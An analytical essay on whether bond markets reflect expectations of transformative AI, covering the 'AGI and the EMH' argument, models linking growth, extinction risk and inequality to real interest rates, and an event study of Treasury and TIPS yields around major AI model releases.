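
*AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, popularized the argument that bond markets contain a forecast of AI. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors know.) In the essay's main example, growth rises from 2% to 30% and the real rate from 3% to 31%. No real rate in their data had exceeded 5%. American 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a yield of −2.4% in 2021.

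Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They were most confident that investors did not expect it to arrive within ten years.

The 31% figure applies only if everyone is certain of explosive growth. To allow for doubt, Chow and colleagues used a standard growth model with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's published probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra estimated them by comparing trends in computing power with estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. Her median date was 2050 in her 2020 report and 2040 in a 2022 update. The model weights each scenario by how much people would value extra consumption in it, and predicted real interest rates well above the actual ones.

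The stochastic discount factor is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, and the price of a safe bond is the average of this factor over all possible states. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the factor could be zero after extinction, when nobody can spend money, or in a world so abundant that nobody needs money. If there is a probability p that one of these happens before a bond matures in T years, the bond's price falls by a share p and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

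| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | Rise in the 10-year real yield | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

An even chance of transformative AI within 30 years adds at most 2.3 points to the 30-year yield, far less than the jump from 3% to 31%. The bond stays valuable because people would still need the money if transformative AI didn't arrive. If the AI is aligned, the increases in the table are upper limits, because money could still have some value after it arrives. For example, if growth rose to 30% only five years before the bond matured, money would keep about a quarter of its usual value at maturity when θ is 1.

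If markets had shared Cotra's median of 2040, the yield on a bond maturing that year would have been up to about four points higher. This fits the yields of late 2022 only if real rates would otherwise have been around −2%. The argument against short timelines was therefore reasonable at the time, but weaker than it appears from the 31% figure.

### Evidence from past growth and interest rates

The prediction relies on a link between expected growth and real rates that economists have had trouble finding in data. Andrews and Farboodi list five studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found a modest or negative relationship.

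Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a paper based on the essay, that such studies often measured the wrong thing. One problem is the time horizon. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth slows for a year or two, so high real rates go with low growth in the short run even if the opposite holds over decades. Another is expected inflation, which many studies estimated from past inflation. In September 2023 this method would have forecast American inflation of 3.7%, the previous year's rate, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Old government bonds also carried a risk of default. One long historical series shows real rates jumping during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared governments would not repay them.

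The paper measures real interest rates directly from inflation-linked bonds in 14 countries. For a wider group of countries, it estimates them by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. It adjusts both measures for default risk and compares them with ten-year growth forecasts from a survey of 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Higher real rates were also followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada.

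The link is positive, but changes in expected growth accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The half-point response is also smaller than the full point that a θ of 1 implies. In their main estimates, Chow and colleagues left out cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, because the data are noisy at such times. The results mostly held when they put these cases back, but the sample includes no case in which growth was expected to jump by ten points, so applying the estimates to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

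The latest version, dated June 2026, keeps the main result. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and realised growth across countries. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite the June version in a study of the natural rate of interest, the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. They report that Federal Reserve officials have been debating how AI will affect the natural rate.

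Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to the risk that everyone dies, so they rely on studies of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another experiment in Malawi, people who learned that they would probably live longer than they had thought invested more in farming and livestock. People who find out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

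These studies support the idea that people invest less when they may not live to see the returns. But a person who expects to die early can still save for their children, and extinction would remove that reason too. Extinction risk could therefore reduce saving more than an individual's risk of death does, if people believed the risk was real.

### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields have risen a lot since the first essay. The usual measure for the United States is the yield on TIPS, government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. On 23 November 2026, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.78% and 30-year TIPS 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The ten-year yield was about one percentage point higher than a year earlier but still well below its record of 4.41%, set in January 2000. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that ten-year TIPS sold at a yield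 of 2.903% on 19 November, up from 2.438% in July and the highest at any auction since 2002. The 30-year yield was −0.6% at the end of 2021, according to Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*.

These yields are still far below what they would be if explosive growth were certain. Together, the 10-year and 30-year yields imply an average real rate of about 3.4% between 2036 and 2056. With a discount rate of 1% and a θ of 1, that corresponds to growth of 2.4% a year. The historical relationship between yields and growth in four countries gives a somewhat higher figure. Chow and colleagues used it to forecast growth of 2.6% a year from the ten-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, though they warned that this took the statistics "far too seriously". Extending the same line to a yield of 2.78% gives growth of nearly 4% a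 year, which is fast for the United States but not explosive.

Even so, the yields are consistent with a higher chance of transformative AI than they were in 2022. How much higher depends on what real rates would be without transformative AI, which nobody can observe. The next table reverses the earlier calculation. It lists possible values of that rate in the first column and, for each one, shows the chance of transformative AI that would explain the November yields if AI accounted for the difference.

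| Real rate without transformative AI | Implied chance by 2036 | Implied chance by 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | 6% |
| 2% | 8% | 30% |
| 1% | 16% | 48% |
| 0% | 24% | 62% |

The ten-year yield is still hard to reconcile with an early arrival of transformative AI. If investors saw an even chance of it by 2036, the real rate without AI would have to be about −4%. The 30-year yield is now weak evidence that markets reject transformative AI within 30 years, because an even chance by 2056 would require a real rate without AI of only about 0.9%.

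Professional forecasts are one source for a reasonable underlying rate. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that forecasters raised their ten-year forecast of American productivity growth from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, and that the equilibrium real rate implied by their forecasts rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%. Both rates fall in the middle of the table.

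But AI almost certainly does not explain the whole gap. Richter attributes the very low yields of 2021 to the Federal Reserve's purchases of TIPS, which it later ended, and the high yields of 2026 to fears of inflation and the growing supply of government debt. In November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose by a quarter of a point in four trading days, which an earlier *US-Anleihen* article (2026) attributes to expectations of tighter Fed policy. Long bonds also usually pay extra because their prices can fall sharply before they mature. Mint's *Inflation protection is on sale* lists faster growth and AI companies' "voracious demand for financing" among the possible reasons for high real yields. That demand can raise rates even if AI is an ordinary technology.

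Forces unrelated to AI can move real interest rates as much as a sizeable chance of transformative AI would. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural rate in advanced economies by about five percentage points over half a century. A rise of one or two points is therefore weak evidence about AI. A real yield of 8% or 10% would be much harder to explain without AI.

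### Whether investors would act on their expectations

The case for trusting bond yields is that investors have a great deal of money at stake. If transformative AI were clearly coming, investors could profit by betting on higher rates, and their bets would raise yields until they reflected the news. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong, investors could make "easily $1 trillion" in the US government bond market alone. They suggested that people who disagreed with the market could bet on rising rates, or borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

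A frequent objection is that investors who bet correctly on short AI timelines could not benefit from their winnings. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that such a bet ties up money until it is of little use to the investor, who will be either dead or so rich that the extra money hardly matters. An investor who expects AI soon would do better to consume more now, but one person's spending is far too small to move the bond market.

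An investor can still profit if more investors come to expect transformative AI before it arrives. Suppose this raises the 30-year real yield from 3.2% to 5.2%. A bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would then lose 45% of its price. Anyone who had shorted it could take the profit years before extinction or abundance made money useless.

This answer requires opinion to shift early enough, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. A professional trader who bets on the end of the world may lose their job if they are wrong and gains nothing if they are right. If most traders therefore ignore the possibility, the few who take it seriously could lose money for years while they wait for the rest. In most markets, a small group of well-informed investors can correct a price by placing large bets, but here they also need many others to reach the same view in time. Bond yields are therefore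 better evidence of what investors expect on average, weighted by wealth, than of what the best-informed investors know.

People might also hold on to their savings in the face of doom, and some readers of the essay doubted that anyone would spend them. They compared humanity to a card player in a losing position, who should play as if the one card that can still win will turn up. Money matters only in futures where people survive, so it makes sense to plan for those.

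The interest-rate equation already includes this reasoning. A saver with a 90% chance of survival values future money at 90% of what it would be worth to them if survival were certain. Rates rise if many people save a little less, even if nobody borrows wildly. The objection is stronger if savings could improve a person's chance of survival or if the survivors would be poor, because both give people a reason to save more, as does the risk of a disaster short of extinction.

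The effect on interest rates also depends heavily on who gains from AI. If most households expect no gains, they have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices roughly reflect investors' expectations weighted by wealth, so the few who become very rich would still drive rates up. But in one model with unequal households, the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth reaches 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

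### Growth that leaves money as valuable as before

The growth term assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people once they are rich. This is plausible if growth means more of the same goods, since a tenth pair of shoes adds little. But Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". AI might also create goods that nobody can buy today. If a treatment that added 50 healthy years of life went on sale in 2045, people might want as much money as possible that year, however rich they already were.

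Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep the value of money high, citing a 2023 paper by Trammell. Aligned AI would then not affect interest rates, though they would still rise if investors expected extinction. In the past, real rates tended to rise with expected growth even though growth also brought new goods, from antibiotics to smartphones. The measured response of half a point per point of growth therefore already includes the effect of new goods at their usual pace. AI would have to create valuable new goods unusually fast, relative to growth, to eliminate this response.

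Habits can also stop growth from raising rates. Suppose people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else. If AI makes everyone ten times richer, nobody feels better off and people value an extra dollar as much as before, so they have no reason to save less. Only the threat of extinction would then raise rates. If people also care about their own living standard, growth still raises rates, but by less. Chow and colleagues report that faster growth still raises rates if people instead compare their consumption with their own past consumption.

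Short-sightedness weakens the predicted effects of both growth and extinction risk on interest rates, because people who don't foresee an event can't adjust their saving to it. Households may well not think 30 years ahead about AI, but interest rates can still move if professional investors do. In the essay's terms, a market is wrong if nobody in it looks ahead.

With new goods and habits, by contrast, investors could expect aligned AI soon, be right, and still accept a real yield of 3%, a possibility the essay's two conclusions do not cover. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the essay, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations did not show up in interest rates. Low yields are hardest to reconcile with a widespread belief that extinction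 is near, because neither new goods nor habits would give people a reason to save for a time when they expect to be dead. Yet the evidence that extinction risk moves interest rates is also the thinnest, and Andrews and Farboodi find that long-term yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

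## How ownership, saving and government debt change the interest-rate prediction

If good news about AI lowers bond yields, the standard interest-rate equation may be incomplete because it describes a single household that consumes the average amount. AI could raise average consumption while making most people poorer. The interest rate would then depend on who gains, who loses and what each of them can buy.

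### Whose consumption sets the rate

Suppose workers consume 60 units a year and owners of capital 40. Over ten years AI doubles total consumption to 200, but workers end up with 30 and owners with 170. The table applies the standard equation to each group, with a discount rate of 1% and relative risk aversion (θ) of 1.

| Whose consumption | Growth per year | Real interest rate that fits this growth |
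|---|---|---|
| Average household | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| Owners | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| Workers | −6.9% | −5.9% |

If everyone could borrow and lend freely, owners would borrow from workers against their own future wealth until both groups' consumption grew at the same rate. The interest rate would then settle at 7.9%, and the average household would be a good model.

The average household is a bad guide to the safe interest rate if something stops people from trading to share the gains and losses from AI. Nobody knows who will own the most valuable AI, and some of the future owners have not founded their companies yet. Workers cannot insure their wages against automation. The safe rate may then reflect the fears of the people who buy safe bonds, even if the average household is about to become rich.

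### A race to own capital before AI arrives

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, keeps identical households but changes what their saving buys. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour, and the wages that workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household receives AI labour in proportion to

(k/K)^λ,

where k is the capital it owns on that day, K is the average, and λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same amount, and the model is equivalent to that of Chow and colleagues without extinction.

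A machine bought today therefore earns its usual return and also brings a larger claim on AI labour if AI arrives. A bond earns only interest. Unless bonds paid more than machines, everyone would borrow to buy machines, so

interest rate ≈ return on capital + strategic premium.

The premium is the chance that AI arrives next year multiplied by the value of the AI labour that one more unit of capital would bring its owner. That value is large because the allocation is permanent and households discount the future by only 1% a year. At that rate, an income that keeps pace with consumption for ever is worth about 99 times its first-year amount.

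Maresca assumes that AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The odds of its arrival come from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and from the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasts give a higher probability of arrival in the next few years than Cotra's do.

| Forecast of AI's arrival | λ | One-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% |
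| Metaculus | 0 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Making wealth matter still more adds little. With λ at 4, the one-year rates are 10.9% and 18.5%.

Households in the race start by saving about 80% of output. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich later. Since they all save equally, nobody gains a larger share, and they would all be better off if they could agree to save less. This much saving lowers the return on capital, but the interest rate stays high because the race has pushed consumption far below its usual level and people expect it to recover. In the standard equation, that expected recovery counts as fast consumption growth.

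The result depends on Maresca's rule that owning bonds gives people no claim on AI labour. If all wealth counted, a bond would be as useful as a machine in the race for AI labour, and the interest rate would equal the return on capital. That return falls as people save, so the race would lower interest rates. The rule is easier to defend if AI arrives suddenly, because anyone who tried to swap bonds for AI companies that day would face prices that had already risen.

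Maresca also fixes the amount of AI labour at the size of the old human workforce. If latecomers could build more AI, they would lose less by missing the first allocation. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate them. The 30-year real yield was about 3.2% in November 2026, far below 12% and also well below the rate the model gives without any race.

### Savers who can buy only safe assets

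Maresca's second paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that households are identical. In its model, some people own shares. Others live on their wages and have no access to risky markets, according to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. These workers save more because they fear for their future purchasing power, and all their extra saving goes into safe assets. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprints, the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, which is the extra return on shares, grows from 6% to over 20%. The effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if AI spreads very fast.

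A small risk is enough to cause such a fall. With a discount rate of 1%, a θ of 2 and ordinary growth of 2%, the standard equation gives a safe rate of 5%. If workers alone set the rate, and each year there is a 1.7% chance that AI halves their consumption, the rate drops to zero. The rate does not depend on how fast the owners' consumption grows, because the owners do not buy the bonds.

They might want to sell them, though. Anyone who could borrow at 0% and buy shares that return 20% would be tempted to borrow heavily, which would push the safe rate back up. The gap can last only if lenders limit how much owners can borrow or shares are risky enough to put owners off. Pension funds also invest many workers' savings in shares. The near-zero rate looks like an extreme case, and Maresca presents it as one, writing that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

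In both papers, people save because AI threatens their wages, but the papers predict different interest rates because they make different assumptions about what people can buy with their savings. In the first, everyone can buy capital, so bonds have to pay more to compete with it. In the second, wage earners can buy only safe assets, so their saving drives up the price of those assets and lowers the interest rate. Real economies contain both workers with brokerage accounts, who resemble the first paper's households, and workers with only bank deposits, who resemble the second paper's workers, so the combined effect on interest rates could be close to zero.

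### When the gains go to people who save more

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Harvard Magazine (2022) reports research in which high earners save 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than the bottom 90% of people born in the same years. With that gap, moving a tenth of national income from ordinary households to high earners would raise saving by 1% to 2% of national income. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), adds that if the workers who gain from AI save more of their pay than those it displaces, total consumption could be weaker than productivity figures suggest.

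In the earlier version of the paper, Caballero argues that this extra saving lowers the return investors require. Share prices then rise, companies invest more, and owners become richer and save even more. Normally the loop slows because each new machine earns less than the last, but AI capital weakens this effect because it can do the work of additional people. The economy can therefore settle with either little AI capital or a great deal.

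The current version changes the interest-rate prediction because the economy needs a period of over-optimism, with share prices above their rational value, to reach the high-capital state. During this period, companies want to invest so much that the real interest rate rises, and owners put off consumption to fund the investment. The rate is lower only once the economy has reached the high-capital state, where workers' wages are also higher. If the optimism ends too early, the economy falls back to its old state. Otherwise, share prices drop but the data centres remain, and the economy stays in the high-capital state.

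Andrews and Farboodi list Caballero's model among the possible reasons that good AI news lowers Treasury yields. The current version of the model supports this only for bonds that mature long after the boom ends. The economy now resembles the boom phase. Liberty Street Economics reports that from late 2025 the major AI companies began investing more than their operations earned and raised over $100 billion of new debt. That much borrowing should push rates up.

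### Growth as security for government debt

Treasury yields can also fall while the safe real rate rises, because the yield on an ordinary government bond adds expected inflation and compensation for risk to that rate. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI could reduce both by making the government better able to pay its debts.

They use rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, federal revenue falls by $572 billion, while mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Medicare's cost depends mainly on how many people turn 65, and Social Security pensions, once claimed, rise with prices rather than wages. Faster growth therefore raises revenue much more than spending, so most of the extra revenue is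 available to pay lenders.

They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth raises the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4%, and would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. They allow for real rates rising with growth, which roughly halves the gain. An extra half point of growth would keep the debt near 124% of GDP in 2055, compared with 172% in the CBO's baseline.

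These effects look too large. A bond pays a fixed sum, so sounder public finances can lower its yield by at most the extra return investors demand for inflation and other risks. The half-point case adds $6.5 trillion to the value of the debt, or about 20%. If a 4% gain corresponds to a 0.7-point fall in yields, a 20% gain corresponds to a fall of about 3.5 points, most of the 5% that 30-year Treasuries pay. The post also gives a second figure for the 0.1-point case, a fall of 1.01 points, and doesn't reconcile it with the first.

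For the same reason, the argument does not apply to a growth explosion. If growth rose from 2% to 10%, the government could easily repay its debt, but with a θ of 1 the safe real rate would rise by eight points, far more than the risk premium could fall. The fiscal effect could outweigh the standard effect only if AI speeds up growth modestly.

Even then, revenue may not keep up with growth. The Yale Budget Lab warns that AI could reduce federal revenue because the government generally taxes capital more lightly than labour (Fortune, 2026). With illustrative tax rates of 30% on wages and 15% on capital income, revenue would rise by only 20% if GDP rose by 32% and workers' share of income fell from 60% to 45%, roughly as in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030. Kung and colleagues instead assume that revenue grows slightly faster than GDP because people move into higher tax brackets.

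Politicians could also give the money away. Kung and colleagues cite the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which used up the late-1990s surpluses within a couple of years. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* adds that much of the projected improvement depends on policymakers spending in ways they have not in the past.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this mechanism in the price of insurance against a US default and found no clear pattern around AI model releases. This counts against a fall in default risk, but it is a weak test of the whole argument because Kung and colleagues attribute the fall in yields to lower expected inflation, a smaller premium for holding long bonds and greater demand for Treasuries as a safe asset. The price of default insurance doesn't directly measure any of these.

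### AI shares as insurance

People who fear that AI will take their income could buy shares in the companies that would receive it. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) works out how this would affect share prices. In the model, each year brings a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so the investor consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%.

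With the model's θ of 4, a dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to the investor after the leap as before. AI companies' dividends also rise 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when investors need money most, so investors accept a high price for them, as people do for insurance.

| Yearly chance of the leap | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
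|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk makes the insurance less valuable, because nobody is left to collect.

The insurance is incomplete because ordinary investors cannot buy founders' stakes or companies that do not exist yet. With access to both, they could protect themselves fully, and most of the price difference would disappear. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model. But part of that gain reflects higher earnings, and the S&P 500 contains many of the same companies.

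Chen's table covers only shares, but the same assumptions determine a safe rate. Without AI it would be 12.8%, which is far too high because θ is large. A 1% yearly chance of the leap lowers it to 10.4%. The rate is 11.1% if a fifth of such leaps cause extinction, and above 12.8% if more than about two thirds do. The assumptions also imply that AI shares return less on average than safe bonds, whereas in Maresca's second paper shares pay over 20 percentage points more than bonds. Chen's investors own shares and use them as protection, but Maresca's threatened workers have no access to them.

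AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper from a human outline. In a preface, Chen warns that a later proposition about when households would want to block AI development is wrong as written and holds only if there is no extinction risk.

### Unequal ownership and extinction

Among these newer models, Chen's gives extinction an explicit probability. In the others, AI affects interest rates through wages, ownership, saving and public debt. None of them includes a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals. Chen does not specify a cause for extinction, and the standard equation likewise gives no cause for its hazard.

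The difference matters because a government could use transfers to repair the harm from unequal ownership, but transfers would do nothing about extinction. In one of Chen's examples, output rises tenfold but households lose half their consumption. A 30% tax on AI owners would leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. Such a transfer would also remove the fear that holds down the safe rate.

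The two dangers also push the safe rate in opposite directions, so it might not move at all if investors expected both.

The standard equation makes a prediction for shares too. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, a share's price divided by its yearly dividend is

1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + (θ − 1)g + m),

where r is the interest rate, g growth, ρ the discount rate and m the extinction hazard. With a θ of 1, growth drops out, because higher interest rates exactly cancel faster-growing dividends. A hazard of 1% a year halves the ratio, from 100 to 50, if the discount rate is 1%.

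In the table, share prices are relative to dividends.

| Model | Safe real rate | Share prices | Equity premium | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equation, as in Chow and colleagues | Rises | Unchanged by growth if θ is 1, lower if θ is higher; lower with extinction risk | None, if the future is certain | Extinction |
| Maresca, 2025 | One-year rate rises to 10–16% | Fixed; people build more capital instead | Negative: capital earns less than bonds | Losing the race for AI labour |
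| Maresca, 2026 | Falls to near zero | Could go either way: dividends grow faster, but buyers require higher returns | Rises from 6% to over 20% | Lower wages for people without shares |
| Caballero | Rises during the boom, lower afterwards | High during the boom, then lower | Not central to the argument | A crash if optimism ends early |
| Kung and colleagues | Rises with growth, while ordinary Treasury yields fall | Outside the model | Held fixed, at 2.6 points for a claim on GDP | None |
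| Chen | Falls by about two points, less with extinction risk | AI shares cost up to twice as much as others | Negative for AI shares | Lost income and extinction |

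## How bond yields have moved when AI models were released

Some of these models predict that good news about AI will raise bond yields, and others predict that it will lower them. Many things besides AI affect yields, so their level can't show which prediction is right. An event study compares yields shortly before and after a particular kind of news. If the timing of AI news is unrelated to other news, the other influences should roughly cancel out over many dates.

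### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi apply this method in a paper last revised in July 2026. They collected the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They chose these four companies because their models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard most consistently. They focus on bonds because a safe bond's payment is fixed, so a change in its price means that investors value future money differently. A share price also depends on the company's future profits.

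Some people learn about a model before its release, and others need time to work out what it implies. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measure the change in yields over two windows: 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, and 30 before to 30 after. In the longer window, yields on ordinary Treasuries fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and they stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell too, so real rates fell, not just expected inflation.

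Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain this by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and repeating the calculation for each set. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. They corrected it for the number of bonds they examined, since one bond among many may show a large fall by chance.

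Companies often release models in quick succession, so the real release dates are more clustered than random dates. A second test therefore keeps the real dates and shifts the yield record forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This requires so much data after each release that the test can use only 22 of the 30 dates. The table gives the corrected p-values from both tests.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
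|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AI forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AI forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, only the first figure meets the usual 5% standard. If there is no reason to prefer either window, doubling the smaller p-value corrects for testing both and gives 0.078. On its own, this evidence is only suggestive.

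### Good news and bad news about AI

The case is stronger when Andrews and Farboodi separate good news about AI progress from bad. To do this, they use Metaculus forecasts of when a company or laboratory will announce the first general AI system, which must pass a demanding conversation test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13.

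The fall in yields comes almost entirely from the 17. In the short window, yields also tended to fall more the further a release brought the forecast date forward. For ten-year TIPS, the rank correlation between the two changes is 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the releases in exactly the same order. In the long window it is only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

If the falls were a coincidence, there would be no obvious reason for them to match forecasts of AI progress. But yields did not rise when AI progress disappointed investors, as they should have if investors were reacting to it. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases may have been good news in other ways. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the 13.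 This only weakly supports their suggestion, because the probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023, leaving little room to rise, and only two of the 13 releases came before 2024.

If yields fall after good news and don't change after bad news, they fall on average, which is odd in a market full of professional traders. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a 20-year bond with a single final payment by about 2%. Investors who expected this gain could buy such bonds a few weeks before each release, which would push yields down in advance. So either AI kept surprising investors in the same direction for three years, or the pattern is partly luck.

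The timing also makes the fall in yields harder to attribute to the release, because it began 10 to 15 trading days earlier. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the early start to leaks. They note that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. A week is shorter than 10 to 15 trading days, though rumours may start earlier. Lustig, Kung and Paron report a more concentrated fall for 17 releases. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days, including 0.066 points within a three-day window.

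### Two bonds that pay on the same date

Under the standard interest-rate equation, real yields may have fallen because investors expected slower growth or because they thought extinction or abundance was less likely to make money useless. Andrews and Farboodi test whether the second explanation could account for the fall by itself.

A Treasury and a TIPS that each make one payment in 20 years might cost $40 and $60. If investors come to see a 10% chance of extinction before the payment date, both prices fall by 10%, to $36 and $54, and the ratio between them stays at two to three. The ratio would also stay the same if investors expected abundance instead. A change in the ratio therefore means that investors have changed their minds about futures in which money still matters.

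Around the 30 releases, the prices of long-dated Treasuries rose relative to those of TIPS with the same maturity. The rise is marginally significant for nine-year bonds and more significant at longer maturities. A change in the probability of doom or abundance therefore cannot fully explain the price changes.

Less fear of extinction could still explain the whole fall in real yields. Suppose each release made investors less afraid of extinction and, separately, led them to expect lower inflation. Less fear would raise the prices of Treasuries and TIPS by the same percentage, while lower expected inflation would raise only the price of Treasuries. Both yields would fall and the ratio of the two prices would change, as in the data. Andrews and Farboodi think long-run inflation expectations may have fallen around the releases. The gap between Treasury and TIPS yields, a common measure of expected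 inflation, also narrowed at every maturity around the 13 disappointing releases, when real yields hardly moved. Some of the change in the ratio may therefore have little to do with the fall in real yields.

### How much investors would have to change their minds

To translate the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use the rates at which investors can agree today to lend in the distant future, from ten years ahead up to 20. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. In the equation r = ρ + θg + m, with the discount rate ρ unchanged, a change in the real rate must satisfy

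change in r = θ × change in g + change in m,

where m, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, now covers abundance as well as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi set θ, relative risk aversion, to 2. The fall then corresponds to 0.049 points less expected growth a year, or to a yearly chance of an extreme outcome that is 0.098 points lower. These are the same number, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098. If θ were 1, the fall in expected growth would also be 0.098 points.

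Many other combinations fit equally well.

| Change in expected growth | Change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome | Change in the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.049 points | none | −0.098 points |
| none | −0.098 points | −0.098 points |
| +0.05 points | −0.198 points | −0.098 points |
| −0.10 points | +0.102 points | −0.098 points |

If the extreme outcome is extinction, the bond market looks the same whether investors have become more optimistic about both growth and safety (third row) or more pessimistic about both (last row).

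The calculation does provide evidence against one other explanation, greater uncertainty about growth. Uncertainty about a permanent growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower rates for lending 20 years ahead more than rates for lending 11 years ahead. But rates fell by similar amounts at all these horizons.

The changes become implausibly large when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, for example from 2% to 0.5%. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start out expecting a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or about one in four per decade, unless their fears grew again between releases.

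Adding up the releases in this way also counts some days more than once. Thirty windows of 61 trading days contain 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800, so the average day falls into more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the implied changes surprisingly large, and consider explanations based on unequal ownership, saving and public debt, in which yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth.

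### How fragile the result is

For their main estimates, Andrews and Farboodi handle the overlap with a regression that divides each day's change in yields among the releases close to that day. This works if every release has the same effect and the effects add up, which is doubtful when some releases are good news and others bad. Whatever the method, overlapping windows do not provide independent evidence. Five of the releases came between 30 January and 27 February 2025, so any other event that lowered yields that winter would make all five appear to have lowered them.

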